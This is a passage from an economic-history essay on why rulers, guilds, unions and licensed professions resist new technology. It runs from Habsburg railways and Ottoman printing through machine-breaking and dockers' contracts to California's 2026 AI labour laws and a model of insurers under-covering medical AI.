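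This argument depends on γ being above 1, and Acemoglu and Robinson offer several reasons why it might be. New technology may enrich rivals, who spend the money on taking power. It may also weaken the ruler's defences. A ruler with 1,000 soldiers and ten provinces, two of them rebellious, can put 500 soldiers in each of those two. If factories make it impossible to guess where the next revolt will start, he has to put 100 in every province. Finally, a ruler who has survived is probably well suited to the country as it is, and may be less suited to it after new technology changes it.

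The ruler's choice also depends on the size of the gain. If the innovation raised output by 50 per cent instead of 10, the partly secure ruler would have only an even chance of surviving a refusal and would allow it. As in Comin and Hobijn's bargain, a moderately better technology is the most likely to be blocked, but here the reason is that citizens are more likely to overthrow a ruler who withholds a much better one.

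### Landed rents and foreign armies

Rulers often receive income from their office that does not grow with technology, such as rents from estates worked by serfs. Suppose μ is 0.15 and the other numbers are as before. The ruler's chance of survival is 65 per cent if he allows the innovation and 70 per cent if he blocks it. If all his income came from taxing output, the extra tax would just outweigh the extra risk, and he would allow it. But if he also receives land rents, he would lose them if he lost office, so he blocks the innovation once his expected rents exceed about 30 per cent of his expected tax revenue.

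An educated workforce gives a ruler less reason to block new industry, because skilled workers make the industry more productive and so raise the tax revenue from it. A ruler may still prefer not to educate people, because they may then organise against him more easily. If technology still advances gradually, as rulers fall and their replacements innovate, tax revenue eventually exceeds the rents that blocking protects, and rulers stop blocking.

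A ruler can also lose office through foreign conquest. Suppose a neighbour has become so strong that a country has a 50 per cent chance of escaping conquest if its ruler blocks a technology, and a 55 per cent chance if he adopts it and the country becomes 10 per cent richer. For the partly secure ruler in the table, adopting is now worth 0.825 × 0.55, or about 0.454, and blocking is worth 0.90 × 0.50, or 0.45, so he narrowly prefers to adopt. In general, a stronger or more advanced neighbour makes blocking less attractive. The model assumes that higher output improves defence, which is more plausible for railways and steel than for department stores.

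### Railways and factories in the nineteenth century

In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometres of railway, Britain 9,797 and Germany 5,856, while the Habsburg Empire had 1,357 and the Russian Empire 501. Acemoglu and Robinson set out to explain this gap. They consider their historical account speculative, and claim only that it gives direct evidence of rulers who acted out of fear of losing power.

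The evidence is strongest for the Habsburgs. Emperor Francis I rejected a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and high officials opposed large factories because they expected industrial workers to spread revolutionary ideas. In Russia, the state feared that factories would concentrate discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. Both governments depended on landowners whose income came from serfs and whose land a new regime could easily seize.

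Both governments changed course after a shock. The Habsburg government began to promote industry after the revolution of 1848. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II freed the serfs and built railways on a large scale. The Russian court had reason to fear industrialisation, which brought unrest in the cities and, in 1905, a revolution. Japan's rulers had restricted foreign trade for two centuries until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The country then industrialised quickly, while its rulers concentrated power in a central government allied with a few rich families.

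British landowners controlled Parliament and let industrialisation proceed. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the House of Lords, which protected landed interests until after 1906, and to the slow extension of the vote, which left aristocrats in government for generations. Many aristocrats also had money in trade. In Germany the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, had been suspicious of railways and hostile to factories in the east, but from the 1850s they allied with industrialists, and they later obtained tariffs on imported grain. An earlier draft by Acemoglu and Robinson explains the American case by strong political competition and a constitution that limited what anyone could extract from office.

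Several of these cases fit less neatly than the table suggests:

- British land rents rose during the first half of the century and fell only from the 1870s, so the landowners who tolerated the early railways were not yet losing by them.
- Germany had more than four times as much railway as the Habsburg Empire by 1850, before the alliance that supposedly made the Junkers secure.
- Russia's tsar Nicholas I allowed more than the single railway that Acemoglu and Robinson credit to his reign. A short line from St Petersburg opened in 1837, and the long one to Moscow, which he ordered himself, opened in 1851.
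- Strong political competition did not stop the American Congress from taxing margarine for 64 years. The model has no equivalent of the dairy farmers, because all its citizens gain from innovation.

Some countries also industrialised slowly without a hostile ruler. On an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, industrial output per head in 1913 was 20 in Russia, 22 in Spain, 26 in Italy and 85 in Germany. Spain's governments had helped railway builders, as Comin and Hobijn noted, and by 1913 Russia had been promoting industry for more than half a century. Fear of revolution probably explains why the Habsburg and Russian railways started late, but it explains much less of how far behind the two empires still were in 1913.

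The labels are also hard to check. Acemoglu and Robinson did not measure μ for any country. They suggest that defeat in the Crimean War both raised the foreign threat to the tsar and weakened him at home. Either change could have ended the blocking, so Russia's reversal does not show which one mattered.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable type in Germany around 1450, but the first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, did not open in Istanbul until 1727. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) explains the delay with a variant of the political replacement effect, in which the ruler fears losing revenue rather than being replaced. In this account, the sultan depends on religious scholars to persuade people that he has a right to tax them, and the scholars' influence came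 from teaching by word of mouth. If a press raised the country's taxable surplus from 100 to 110, but cheap books weakened the scholars so that he could collect only 25 per cent instead of 30, his revenue would fall from 30 to 27.5.

A ruler who feels threatened by a technology can ban it or permit only its harmless uses. In Istanbul, Jewish printers opened a press in 1493 and Armenian printers opened one in 1567, each using their own script. Coşgel and colleagues argue that banning printing in Arabic script was easier than inspecting every title. The sultans' quick adoption of firearms, which made taxes easier to collect, suggests they did not oppose new technology in general. European rulers depended less on the Church by 1450, so they censored particular books but allowed printing.

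The evidence that anyone excluded the Arabic script from printing is weak. Many histories cite a decree of 1485 by Bayezid II, confirmed by Selim I in 1515, that punished printing with death, but Coşgel and colleagues noted that nobody had found the decree. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Schwartz traced the story to early modern Europe. According to Blair's *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023), the earliest source was a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who gave no evidence. Schwartz could confirm only two sultans' decrees on printing, one from 1588 that protected Italian merchants who imported books in Arabic script, and the licence of 1727.

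Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, adds that Bayezid received a printed geography book as a gift in 1483, the year to which Thevet dated the ban. She thinks demand for printed books was so low that imports could meet it. Coşgel and colleagues had earlier inferred some severe restriction because no Muslim press had operated before the licence of 1727, and because the licence described unveiling the new art "like a bride", which implies that something had kept it hidden. Low demand would explain the lack of presses equally well.

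Sales after 1727 seem to support her. According to Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, the licensed press produced 12,500 copies of seventeen works by 1742 and closed soon after its founder's death because too few people bought them. But the licence excluded religious books, which Jewish, Armenian and Greek readers mostly bought, so the poor sales of dictionaries and histories are weak evidence about demand for a printed Qur'an. The government lifted that restriction in 1802. In the decade after 1831, Ottoman presses published 278 books, of which 22 per cent were religious. Unmet demand for religious books may have been part of the explanation, but lifting the restriction did not lead to a surge in religious printing.

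The only restriction with a clear date and content is the exclusion of religious books between 1727 and 1802. The earlier ban is unproven, and the Ottoman delay is weak evidence that a ruler's fears can hold back a technology for centuries.

### Public chatbots and state rivalry

China regulates generative AI more strictly when it is offered to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a factory can use a model with few political conditions.

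This resembles the partial permission in Coşgel and colleagues' model more than the yes-or-no choice in Acemoglu and Robinson's. The government keeps most of the economic gain and restricts the use that could weaken its control of information. AI can also strengthen a government, for example by reading messages for a censor, much as firearms strengthened the sultans. Acemoglu and Robinson's model cannot represent an innovation that makes a ruler safer, because its γ is never below 1.

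China and the United States both describe AI as a contest between states. China's 2017 development plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed for world leadership by 2030. In 2025 its cabinet set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027. The American government titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This makes sense in the model, where a less advanced rival is less of a threat.

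It is harder to show that rivalry changed what either government did. In the model, a foreign threat matters only to a ruler who would otherwise have blocked the technology, and neither government was obviously about to block AI. A government can also cite a rival to justify what it already wanted to do. Rivalry better explains why the governments hurried than why they allowed AI at all. The model also assumes that innovation has no cost to society, so it cannot show whether hurrying is wise.

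### Evidence against the model

The most important test requires someone to rate how secure governments are before looking at their AI policies. Otherwise, a defender of the model can call any government that blocks AI "partly secure" and any that allows it "secure" or "contested". North Korea keeps nearly all its people off the global internet, although one family has ruled since the 1940s. If the family is as safe as its record suggests, the model is wrong about North Korea. If the family is safe only because it blocks the internet, the length of its rule is a poor measure of μ.

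Looking at which uses of AI governments restrict would also help separate the two explanations. If governments mostly restrict AI where it threatens jobs, and leave alone the uses that help people organise or find banned information, then lobbying by economic losers explains more than rulers' fears of losing power. Some restrictions fit neither explanation. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in 2023 over privacy, although Italian governments change often and should, on this model, be among the keenest to allow new technology. The model has only one ruler, so it cannot represent an independent regulator.

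Whether rivalry drives adoption is simpler to test. If relations between China and the United States improved and both kept pushing AI into their economies at the same speed, that would show the foreign threat was not driving them.

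## Workers, guilds and unions: from machine-breaking to bargained delay

Few workers can veto a technology as a ruler can, or have the money to buy a law against it. When machines threatened their trades, guilds persuaded town councils to ban the machines, crowds broke them, and unions negotiated contracts that set terms for their use. Guilds needed councils willing to enforce their monopolies, and crowds needed governments that hesitated to send soldiers. Unions need employers who cannot easily move the work elsewhere.

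### Guilds and the size of the market

A guild was an association of people who practiced the same craft in the same town, usually with a legal monopoly there. In *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (2014), the economists Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente asked why skilled workers formed guilds to block new techniques and why the guilds later disappeared. They concluded that resistance rises and then falls as the market grows.

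Suppose a machine costs a fixed 100 a year to keep and saves its owner 1 for every customer. The skilled workers it would replace earn a rent of 0.6 per customer. In a town of 80 customers the machine would lose money, so the workers have nothing to fight. With 150 customers the owner would gain 50 and the workers would lose 90, so they can outspend him to block it. With 400 customers he would gain 300 and they would lose 240, so he can outspend them. Workers therefore block the machine only when the town has between 100 and 250 customers. This example simplifies Desmet and Parente's model, in which a larger market also brings stiffer competition, which leaves firms larger and better able to carry a fixed cost.

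They tested the prediction on Italian guilds from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century and found that guilds were most common in mid-sized markets, as predicted. The evidence about machines is indirect, because the data cover guilds but not the techniques they stopped. Guilds also trained apprentices, fixed prices and supported widows. Italian rulers abolished many of them by decree in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, so market growth cannot fully explain their decline.

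The example suggests why a trade might find AI harder to block than a single-purpose machine. If the fixed cost falls from 100 to 10, workers can outspend the owner only when there are between 10 and 25 customers, and if it falls to zero they never can. A developer that has already trained a general-purpose model for other customers can offer it to a small trade for little more than the cost of adapting it. But the calculation assumes that the side with more money wins, and the American dairy farmers showed that this is not always true.

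Historians disagree about how often guilds opposed new techniques. S. R. Epstein argued in a 1998 article that guilds helped techniques spread, because they organised apprenticeship and journeymen carried skills from town to town. Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *The European Guilds* (2019), concluded from a large collection of cases that guilds mostly served their members at the expense of everyone else. A guild could spread the methods its members used and also fight those that would replace them. According to Mokyr, scribes' guilds resisted the printing press in the 1460s, but not for long. Printers then formed guilds, and as late as 1772 the master printers of Basel legally stopped Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

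### Which stories of suppression hold up

The best-known stories about guild power involve murdered inventors, and they have the weakest sources. Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867) tells of a ribbon loom in Danzig that wove several pieces at once. The city's authorities, fearing that it would put weavers out of work, supposedly had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Marx took the story from a book that the Italian abbot Secondo Lancellotti published in Venice in 1636, which repeated what Anthony Müller had seen in Danzig about fifty years earlier. Some retellings make Müller the victim. Because the report is second-hand and so late, the killing is at best a rumour.

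The bans on the same loom are much better evidence, because they have dates and issuing authorities. Marx lists a prohibition in Cologne in 1676 and an imperial edict for all Germany in 1685, which a later emperor renewed in 1719. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765. The imperial ban was probably not obeyed everywhere, since it had to be renewed after 34 years. In the meantime, manufacturers in Basel, outside the emperor's reach, built a large export trade on the loom.

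Mokyr repeats, without giving a source, a Roman story in which the emperor Tiberius, who had interests in glassmaking, ordered the inventor of unbreakable glass to be strangled. In Petronius's novel the *Satyricon* the emperor has the man beheaded, while in Pliny the Elder's account the inventor loses his workshop. In both, the motive is fear that gold and other metals would lose their value, not a wish to protect glassmakers. Pliny doubted the story.

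Less dramatic cases, in which the authorities restricted a machine without harming its inventor, are more reliable. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith invented an improved lathe. Under the influence of the metal turners' guild, the city council made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft, then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. In England a law of 1551 prohibited the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth, and Parliament did not repeal it until 1809. Mokyr believes the authorities enforced the law until the late eighteenth century, although the machine also appears in the seventeenth century under another name.

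### Machine-breaking in Britain and France

Workers in both Britain and France attacked machines during the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr argued that Britain's advantage was a government that consistently sided with innovators, and that resistance seems to have been more successful in France. French journeymen's associations used sabotage and arson to hold back the Hollander, a machine that beat rags into pulp for paper. In 1789 a crowd in Saint-Étienne destroyed the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, a hardware maker interested in mass-producing flatware. French armourers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempts to make muskets from interchangeable parts, a method later known as the American System.

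Mokyr offered this as a possible reason why Britain industrialised first, but admitted that the size of the difference is hard to test. He did not know what effect the riots in northern France's woollen trades had. French policy also changed several times between 1780 and 1830, from the weak conservatism of the last kings to Napoleon's active support for new techniques. The economic historian Robert Allen offers a rival explanation, that wages were lower in France, so labour-saving machines were often unprofitable there.

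The British state treated machine-breakers much more harshly. The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and the North who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, though dislike of new machinery was only part of their motive. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offence, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties.

The state sided with the owners for several reasons. The landowners who controlled Parliament had little to lose from textile machines. Workers had no vote, and from 1799 to 1824 the law forbade them to form unions. Officials also worried about foreign competition. After riots against cotton machines in 1779, Lancashire magistrates resolved that destroying the machines would only move them elsewhere, and that a national ban would establish them abroad at the expense of British trade. In Mokyr's account, the woollen industry declined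 in the West Country, where workers were well organised against machines, which supports the magistrates' view. Finally, the government was at war with revolutionary France and saw any armed crowd as a political danger.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England, who relied on threshing grain by hand for much of their winter work, had more success. In the summer of 1830 they began to destroy threshing machines in Kent, and the unrest grew to nearly 3,000 recorded incidents, many announced by letters signed with the invented name "Captain Swing". Historians had variously blamed bad weather, poor relief and the enclosure of common land.

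Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Rage against the Machines* (2020), tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. No census of the machines exists, so they searched newspapers from 66 English and Welsh towns for advertisements for farms and farm equipment that mentioned one. About 26 per cent of parishes with such an advertisement had a riot, compared with about 14 per cent of those without, and the connection was stronger for attacks on machines.

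Parishes with machines might have been more restless for other reasons, so Caprettini and Voth used the soil's suitability for wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, to predict where farmers would adopt them. Riots cannot change the soil, so if good wheat land had more unrest, the machines are a plausible cause. This works only if wheat land did not lead to unrest in some other way, and it may have, because wheat farming offered little work in winter. The advertisements also miss many machines, since most farms were not for sale, which probably makes the measured difference between parishes too small.

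The courts sentenced about 250 rioters to death, though only 19 were hanged, and nearly 500 were transported to Australia. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and Mokyr also counts the riots as a success. By contrast, he writes, British handloom weavers, who were as threatened as any group ever was, rioted in the 1820s but failed to slow the power loom.

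The weavers lived closer together, which should have made them better organised, so organisation cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that farmers gained little from the threshing machine. Where labour was plentiful, a farmer who stopped hiring threshers still paid for them through the local tax that supported the parish poor. Some magistrates urged farmers to give the machines up, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reprimanded them in December 1830. In Comin and Hobijn's terms, the threshing machine had a low *d* and the power loom a high one, and riots can block a technology only if it offers a modest improvement.

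### How the Pacific dockers sold their rules

Unions gained power after the mid-nineteenth century, and resistance moved into workplaces and negotiations. Mokyr finds such resistance in British shoemaking, shipbuilding, cotton spinning and printing, though he says it often failed. Unlike a crowd, a union can offer to stop resisting in return for payment.

The best-known example is the 1960 Mechanization and Modernization Agreement between the longshoremen's union on the American Pacific coast and the shipping companies' association. Union rules had limited the weight of each load, fixed the size of work gangs and sometimes made men unpack and repack cargo that was ready to move. The companies wanted to end these rules, which would become even more costly with container ships like those Matson had begun running to Hawaii in 1958.

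The union gave up most of the rules. In return the companies paid about $5 million a year into a fund, promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of machines, and guaranteed them pay for 35 hours a week if machines reduced their work. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years received $7,920. Trade then grew so fast, partly because of the Vietnam War, that the companies never had to pay the wage guarantee.

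The agreement overcame the obstacles that, according to Mokyr, make compensation rare. A register already listed the losers, a fixed annual payment kept them from inflating their losses, and the employers' association collected the money from the winners. But the agreement protected only men who were already fully registered, not casual dockers or the young men employers would otherwise have hired later. In 1971 the union began a strike that lasted 134 days in all, partly over who would pack containers at inland depots, which the earlier agreement had not settled.

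### Ports and film studios in the 2020s

Dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts have resisted automation more firmly. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off contract talks in June 2024 over a gate system in Mobile, Alabama, that processed lorries without union workers. A three-day strike in October closed ports from Maine to Texas. The resulting six-year contract, which members ratified in February 2025, raises wages by 61.5 per cent and runs until 30 September 2030.

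The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that operates without human involvement. Employers may install semi-automated equipment, such as yard cranes that a worker supervises remotely, but must add union jobs alongside it. This slows automation and puts part of the saving from each new crane into wages. The union can secure these terms because a ship bound for New York has few other places to unload. Shipping lines can still send some cargo through Canada or the Pacific coast, which limits how much the union can demand.

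Hollywood writers sought limits on AI rather than a ban. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which nothing an AI produces counts as literary or source material. This protects pay, because writers earn less and receive a smaller credit for adapting existing material. Studios must disclose any AI-generated text they give a writer and cannot require writers to use AI, although writers may use it with the studio's consent. The guild also reserved the right to object to AI being trained on its members' scripts, an issue that is part of the wider dispute over copyright.

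The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, reached a settlement with the studios in November 2023 after a 118-day strike. Under the agreement, studios must get an actor's consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, before they make or use the actor's digital replica. When a replica does work that the actor would have done on set, the studio must pay for the days it replaced. A studio that plans to use a wholly synthetic performer instead of a human must notify the union and bargain over it. Video game actors, who ended a separate strike in 2025, can also suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, so that companies cannot use replicas of the actors' voices to weaken it.

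These terms bind only the companies that signed them. A firm outside the studios' bargaining association can make a film with synthetic actors without any obligation to the unions, whereas a cargo owner has no nearby port outside the dockers' control. The 2023 film and television contracts also ran for less than three years, expiring on 1 May 2026 for writers and 30 June 2026 for actors. Clauses written for the video generators of 2023 therefore came up for renewal when the generators were much better, and the unions have to win those clauses again at every renewal.

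### What members of parliament propose

Most workers have no union contract, so any protection they get from AI depends largely on legislators. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studies what legislators say about AI and work, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026.

An initial search for words related to AI and automation left 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that dealt with work, about one in 285 of all the speeches searched. For each, the model recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done, without access to the speaker's party. On whether a speech concerned work, the model's labels matched a person's for 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches and 85.8 per cent of 190 chosen for their difficulty.

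The results are shares of all the responses that speakers mentioned in those 5,317 speeches:

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for firms adopting AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI literacy |
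| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

Even the restriction figure overstates how much legislators talk about protecting jobs. Its largest part, 36.1 per cent, concerns copyright, media and the creative industries. Safeguards against displacement make up 27.2 per cent of it, or about 6 per cent of all responses. Human oversight and the management of workers by algorithm make up 13 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all responses. Chueri and Törnberg used an exploratory method to sort these topics, so the smaller shares are rough.

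Parties differ mainly over whether AI is a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view presented it as one, and those parties mainly favoured restricting it. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally but still leaned towards enabling AI, although they are historically the parties of organised labour. Radical-right parties did not take up the issue, even though earlier research found more support for them among workers exposed to automation. Governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition parties did.

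Little of this resembles the compensation Mokyr describes. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced enough losers to demand it. They warn that visible job losses could quickly change the pattern.

Speeches are weak evidence about laws, because coalition partners, courts, officials, unions and employers all affect what a parliament passes. A government can announce funding for AI research in a speech and restrict AI surveillance in a clause that nobody debates. Talk of restriction comes disproportionately from parties with few seats or no ministers, so restriction may make up a larger share of speech than of legislation. The study could also understate restriction, because it covers only national chambers and American states make many laws about work. The sample includes the US Congress, which leans strongly towards opportunity, but not the California legislature.

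### What California's unions asked for and what they got

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill on managers' use of AI. The following February, Piedmont Exedra's *'Be on the right side of history'* reports, national and state union leaders, some from states that vote early in presidential primaries, came to Sacramento to press him. They wanted limits on managers' use of predictive AI, advance notice of job cuts caused by AI, and curbs on workplace surveillance. Their message was that he had to act if he hoped to be president. On 30 September 2026 he signed four bills that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored.

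The bills had become much weaker by the time they were signed. The table compares earlier versions of two of them with the signed text and also includes a bill that failed.

| Bill | What an earlier version contained | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947, on firing and discipline | Covered contractors; banned software that predicts behaviour; restricted pay based on personal data; let workers sue | Covers employees only; a person must corroborate a decision that relies mainly on software; state officials enforce it, with a $500 penalty per violation |
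| SB 951, on layoffs | 90 days' notice when technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of staff; first claim on other jobs at larger employers; notice when hiring stopped | More detail in the 60 days' notice that employers already owe for mass layoffs |
| AB 2027, on training data | Banned the use of workers' personal information to train AI that would replace them | Nothing; a committee held it in May 2026 |

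The March version of SB 947 called for an independent investigation whenever software helped with a decision to discipline or dismiss a worker (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, *SB 947*, 2026). The final text bars employers from relying solely on software and requires a human check where they relied on it "primarily" (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). The reviewer may use the same data that produced the software's recommendation, so a manager may satisfy the law by rereading the productivity figures behind a low score, without learning anything new. But once someone shows that software was used, the employer bears the burden of proof. The law takes effect in July 2027, and a union contract can waive it if the contract offers its own protections.

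The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill undid compromises made in 2025, according to Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI's effect on employment in California*. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, replied that he had made many concessions to employers. "We want these systems to be used," he said, provided that people oversee them.

The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) dropped one employer duty after another from the layoff bill. The final version, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies to layoffs of 50 or more people at sites that employ at least 75, as well as to closures and distant relocations. If AI was a substantial cause, the employer has to state which jobs and tasks AI will take over. An earlier draft also required employers to report when they stopped hiring for an occupation, but the final version only requires a state agency to study the matter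 by 2028, so employers that shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave still have nothing to report.

Even the reports employers do make may be unreliable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, 59 per cent of whom admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Employers who now have to give extra details whenever they blame AI have a reason to blame it less, so the new figures could understate its role.

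AB 2027 came closest to the longshoremen's bargain, because workers who control the data needed to automate their jobs have something to sell. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded opposition from a group of trade associations, and LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026) shows that the bill never left committee. The other two bills signed on 30 September ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and its use to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. They protect privacy and dignity but have little effect on how many people a firm employs.

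California did ban replacing workers with AI, mostly where the public is the employer. Earlier in September Newsom signed a bill that stops the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be human. A state university does not lose its market to a cheaper rival as a private firm can, and the teachers' unions that sponsored the bills represent voters legislators depend on. A lighter rule for private companies requires them to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. A nurses' union also won a requirement that licensed health professionals continue to make the decisions in clinical practice.

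Observers could reasonably disagree about who won. An earlier headline for Johnson (2026), the CalMatters story *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, had "only some" in place of "most." "Most" is fair by the number of bills, but "only some" is closer by what the bills would have cost employers who want to automate, because the signed laws add paperwork and a human check to particular decisions in private firms but still let employers decide whether to automate.

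## Licensed professions as gatekeepers

California's unions needed two years of lobbying to get a human check on some of the decisions that employers make with software. Doctors, lawyers and therapists start from a stronger position because the law already reserves their work for licence holders. Anyone who does that work without a licence breaks the law, however well they do it. A company that wants its AI to do a profession's whole job therefore needs a change in the law, or at least a generous reading of it.

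That reading often comes from members of the profession, because many licensing boards consist largely of practitioners. In the 2000s, shops and kiosks in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board were practising dentists, and the board sent dozens of letters telling these businesses to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity from antitrust law, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it.

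A tool also needs someone to pay for it. Medicare, the American public insurer for people over 65, sets a fee for each service with advice from a committee that the American Medical Association convenes. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) cites research showing that specialties closer to this committee obtain higher fees, and evidence that physician groups' political spending influences state laws on what other health workers may do. The paper also models what could happen when a profession with this much influence helps decide whether insurers pay for AI.

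### From support to opposition

Suppose a radiologist earns a fee of 1 for reading an X-ray and writing the report, and the time it takes is worth 0.5 to her, so her margin is 0.5. AI that takes the measurements for her saves 0.25 without changing the fee, so she gains 0.25 on each X-ray. Later the AI can read the X-ray without her, and the insurer stops paying for her report. She loses the margin of 0.5 and keeps the saving of 0.25, so she is 0.25 worse off than before AI existed.

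In practice some X-rays are harder than others, so this change happens gradually. Fooken and colleagues measure AI capability, q, on a scale where the difficulty of reports follows a bell curve centred on zero. AI can assist with a report once q reaches the report's difficulty. It can replace the report only when q exceeds the difficulty by a further amount, δ, because an assistant's mistakes can be caught and an unsupervised reader's cannot. The providers' average gain per case is

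s(q) = bΦ(q) − θeΦ(q − δ)

where Φ(q) is the share of the bell curve below q, and so the share of reports that AI can assist with. Φ(q − δ) is the share it can do alone. The saving from assistance is b, the margin on each report is θ, and e is the number of paid reports per case that AI could eventually displace. The radiologist's figures correspond to b = 1/4, θ = 1/2 and e = 1, and Fooken and colleagues set δ at 1.

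At first, each improvement brings many more reports within reach of assistance and very few within reach of full automation, so the gain rises. It peaks where the savings on newly assisted reports equal the margin lost on newly displaced ones. With a bell curve that point is

δ/2 + ln(b/θe)/δ = 0.5 + ln(0.5) ≈ −0.19

After that the gain shrinks, and it reaches zero near q = 0.69. At that point AI can assist providers with about 75 per cent of reports, which saves them 0.19 per case, and replace them in about 38 per cent, which costs them the same amount. Beyond it, AI leaves providers worse off, with a loss that approaches 0.25 per case.

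Providers eventually oppose AI only if the most they could lose from it, θe, is larger than what they save, b. If AI could never displace more than 0.4 of a report per case, they would lose at most 0.2, less than the 0.25 they save, and would support it at every level of capability. The same radiologists may therefore welcome software that measures tumours and oppose software that clears normal scans, even if both are equally good for patients.

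### Why better AI widens the gap

In the model, an insurer or public payer chooses the share of cases in which it will pay for care that uses AI. It weighs patients' interests against the providers' gain, and the providers influence it through official advice, lobbying and publicity. In the worked example, its weight on patients, λ, is 0.75, so it will give up a dollar of benefit to patients for 75 cents of benefit to providers. The table, calculated from the example, compares the share of cases that would be best for patients with the share the payer chooses.

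| Capability q | Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can do alone | Providers' gain per case | Best share of cases for patients | Share the payer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | +0.03 | 42% | 43% |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | +0.05 | 44% | 48% |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | −0.18 | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% | −0.24 | 55% | 39% |

While AI mostly assists providers, their influence leads the payer to use it slightly too widely. Once AI starts to replace them, the payer uses it too little, and the shortfall grows as AI improves. The payer stops extending AI to more cases when the benefit to patients, multiplied by λ, equals the providers' loss. At q = 1, providers lose about 0.04 per case, so the payer doesn't use AI in cases where patients would gain up to 0.05. At q = 3, providers lose 0.24 per case, and the payer doesn't use AI in cases where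 patients would gain up to 0.32, nearly a third of the fee for a report.

The gap can widen even as the use of AI grows. In the example, use starts to recover at about q = 2.7 because patients gain more and more from AI, but the best share for them grows faster. Fooken and colleagues found that the gap can instead narrow if better AI lets the payer quickly extend coverage to much harder cases, because AI may be less able to work alone on the newest of those cases than on the earlier ones.

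This differs from Comin and Hobijn's lobbying model, in which a much better technology overcomes the barrier. Here, the better the AI is, the more the profession loses, and the payer cares about that loss.

### Buying consent with extra reviews

The payer can also deal with the opposition by requiring a licensed person to check or sign what the AI produced. At q = 2 in the example, a paid review would serve patients best in about 16 per cent of AI cases, mostly the hard ones. A payer that sets both the coverage of AI and the review rule requires reviews in about 33 per cent. At q = 3 it requires them in 19 per cent, although patients would want them in only 2 per cent.

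The extra reviews return some of the lost income to providers, who then tolerate more AI. Under-use begins at about q = 1.01 instead of 0.69, and at q = 2 the payer covers AI in 43 per cent of cases instead of 40. The payer could instead pay providers each time they used AI, but that would cost patients more. The extra reviews are worth 0.083 per AI case to providers and cost patients only 0.056, because some reviews catch errors. The reviews may also be less visible to voters than a cash payment.

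Patients are still worse off in this example than if an independent body had set the review rule. At q = 2, their average loss over all cases is about 0.032, compared with 0.014. This result depends on the radiologists' practice keeping what the AI saves. If a hospital keeps the savings instead, the professionals turn against AI much sooner, at about q = 0.07, and for some very capable AI (q between about 2.85 and 4.12) the extra reviews leave patients better off.

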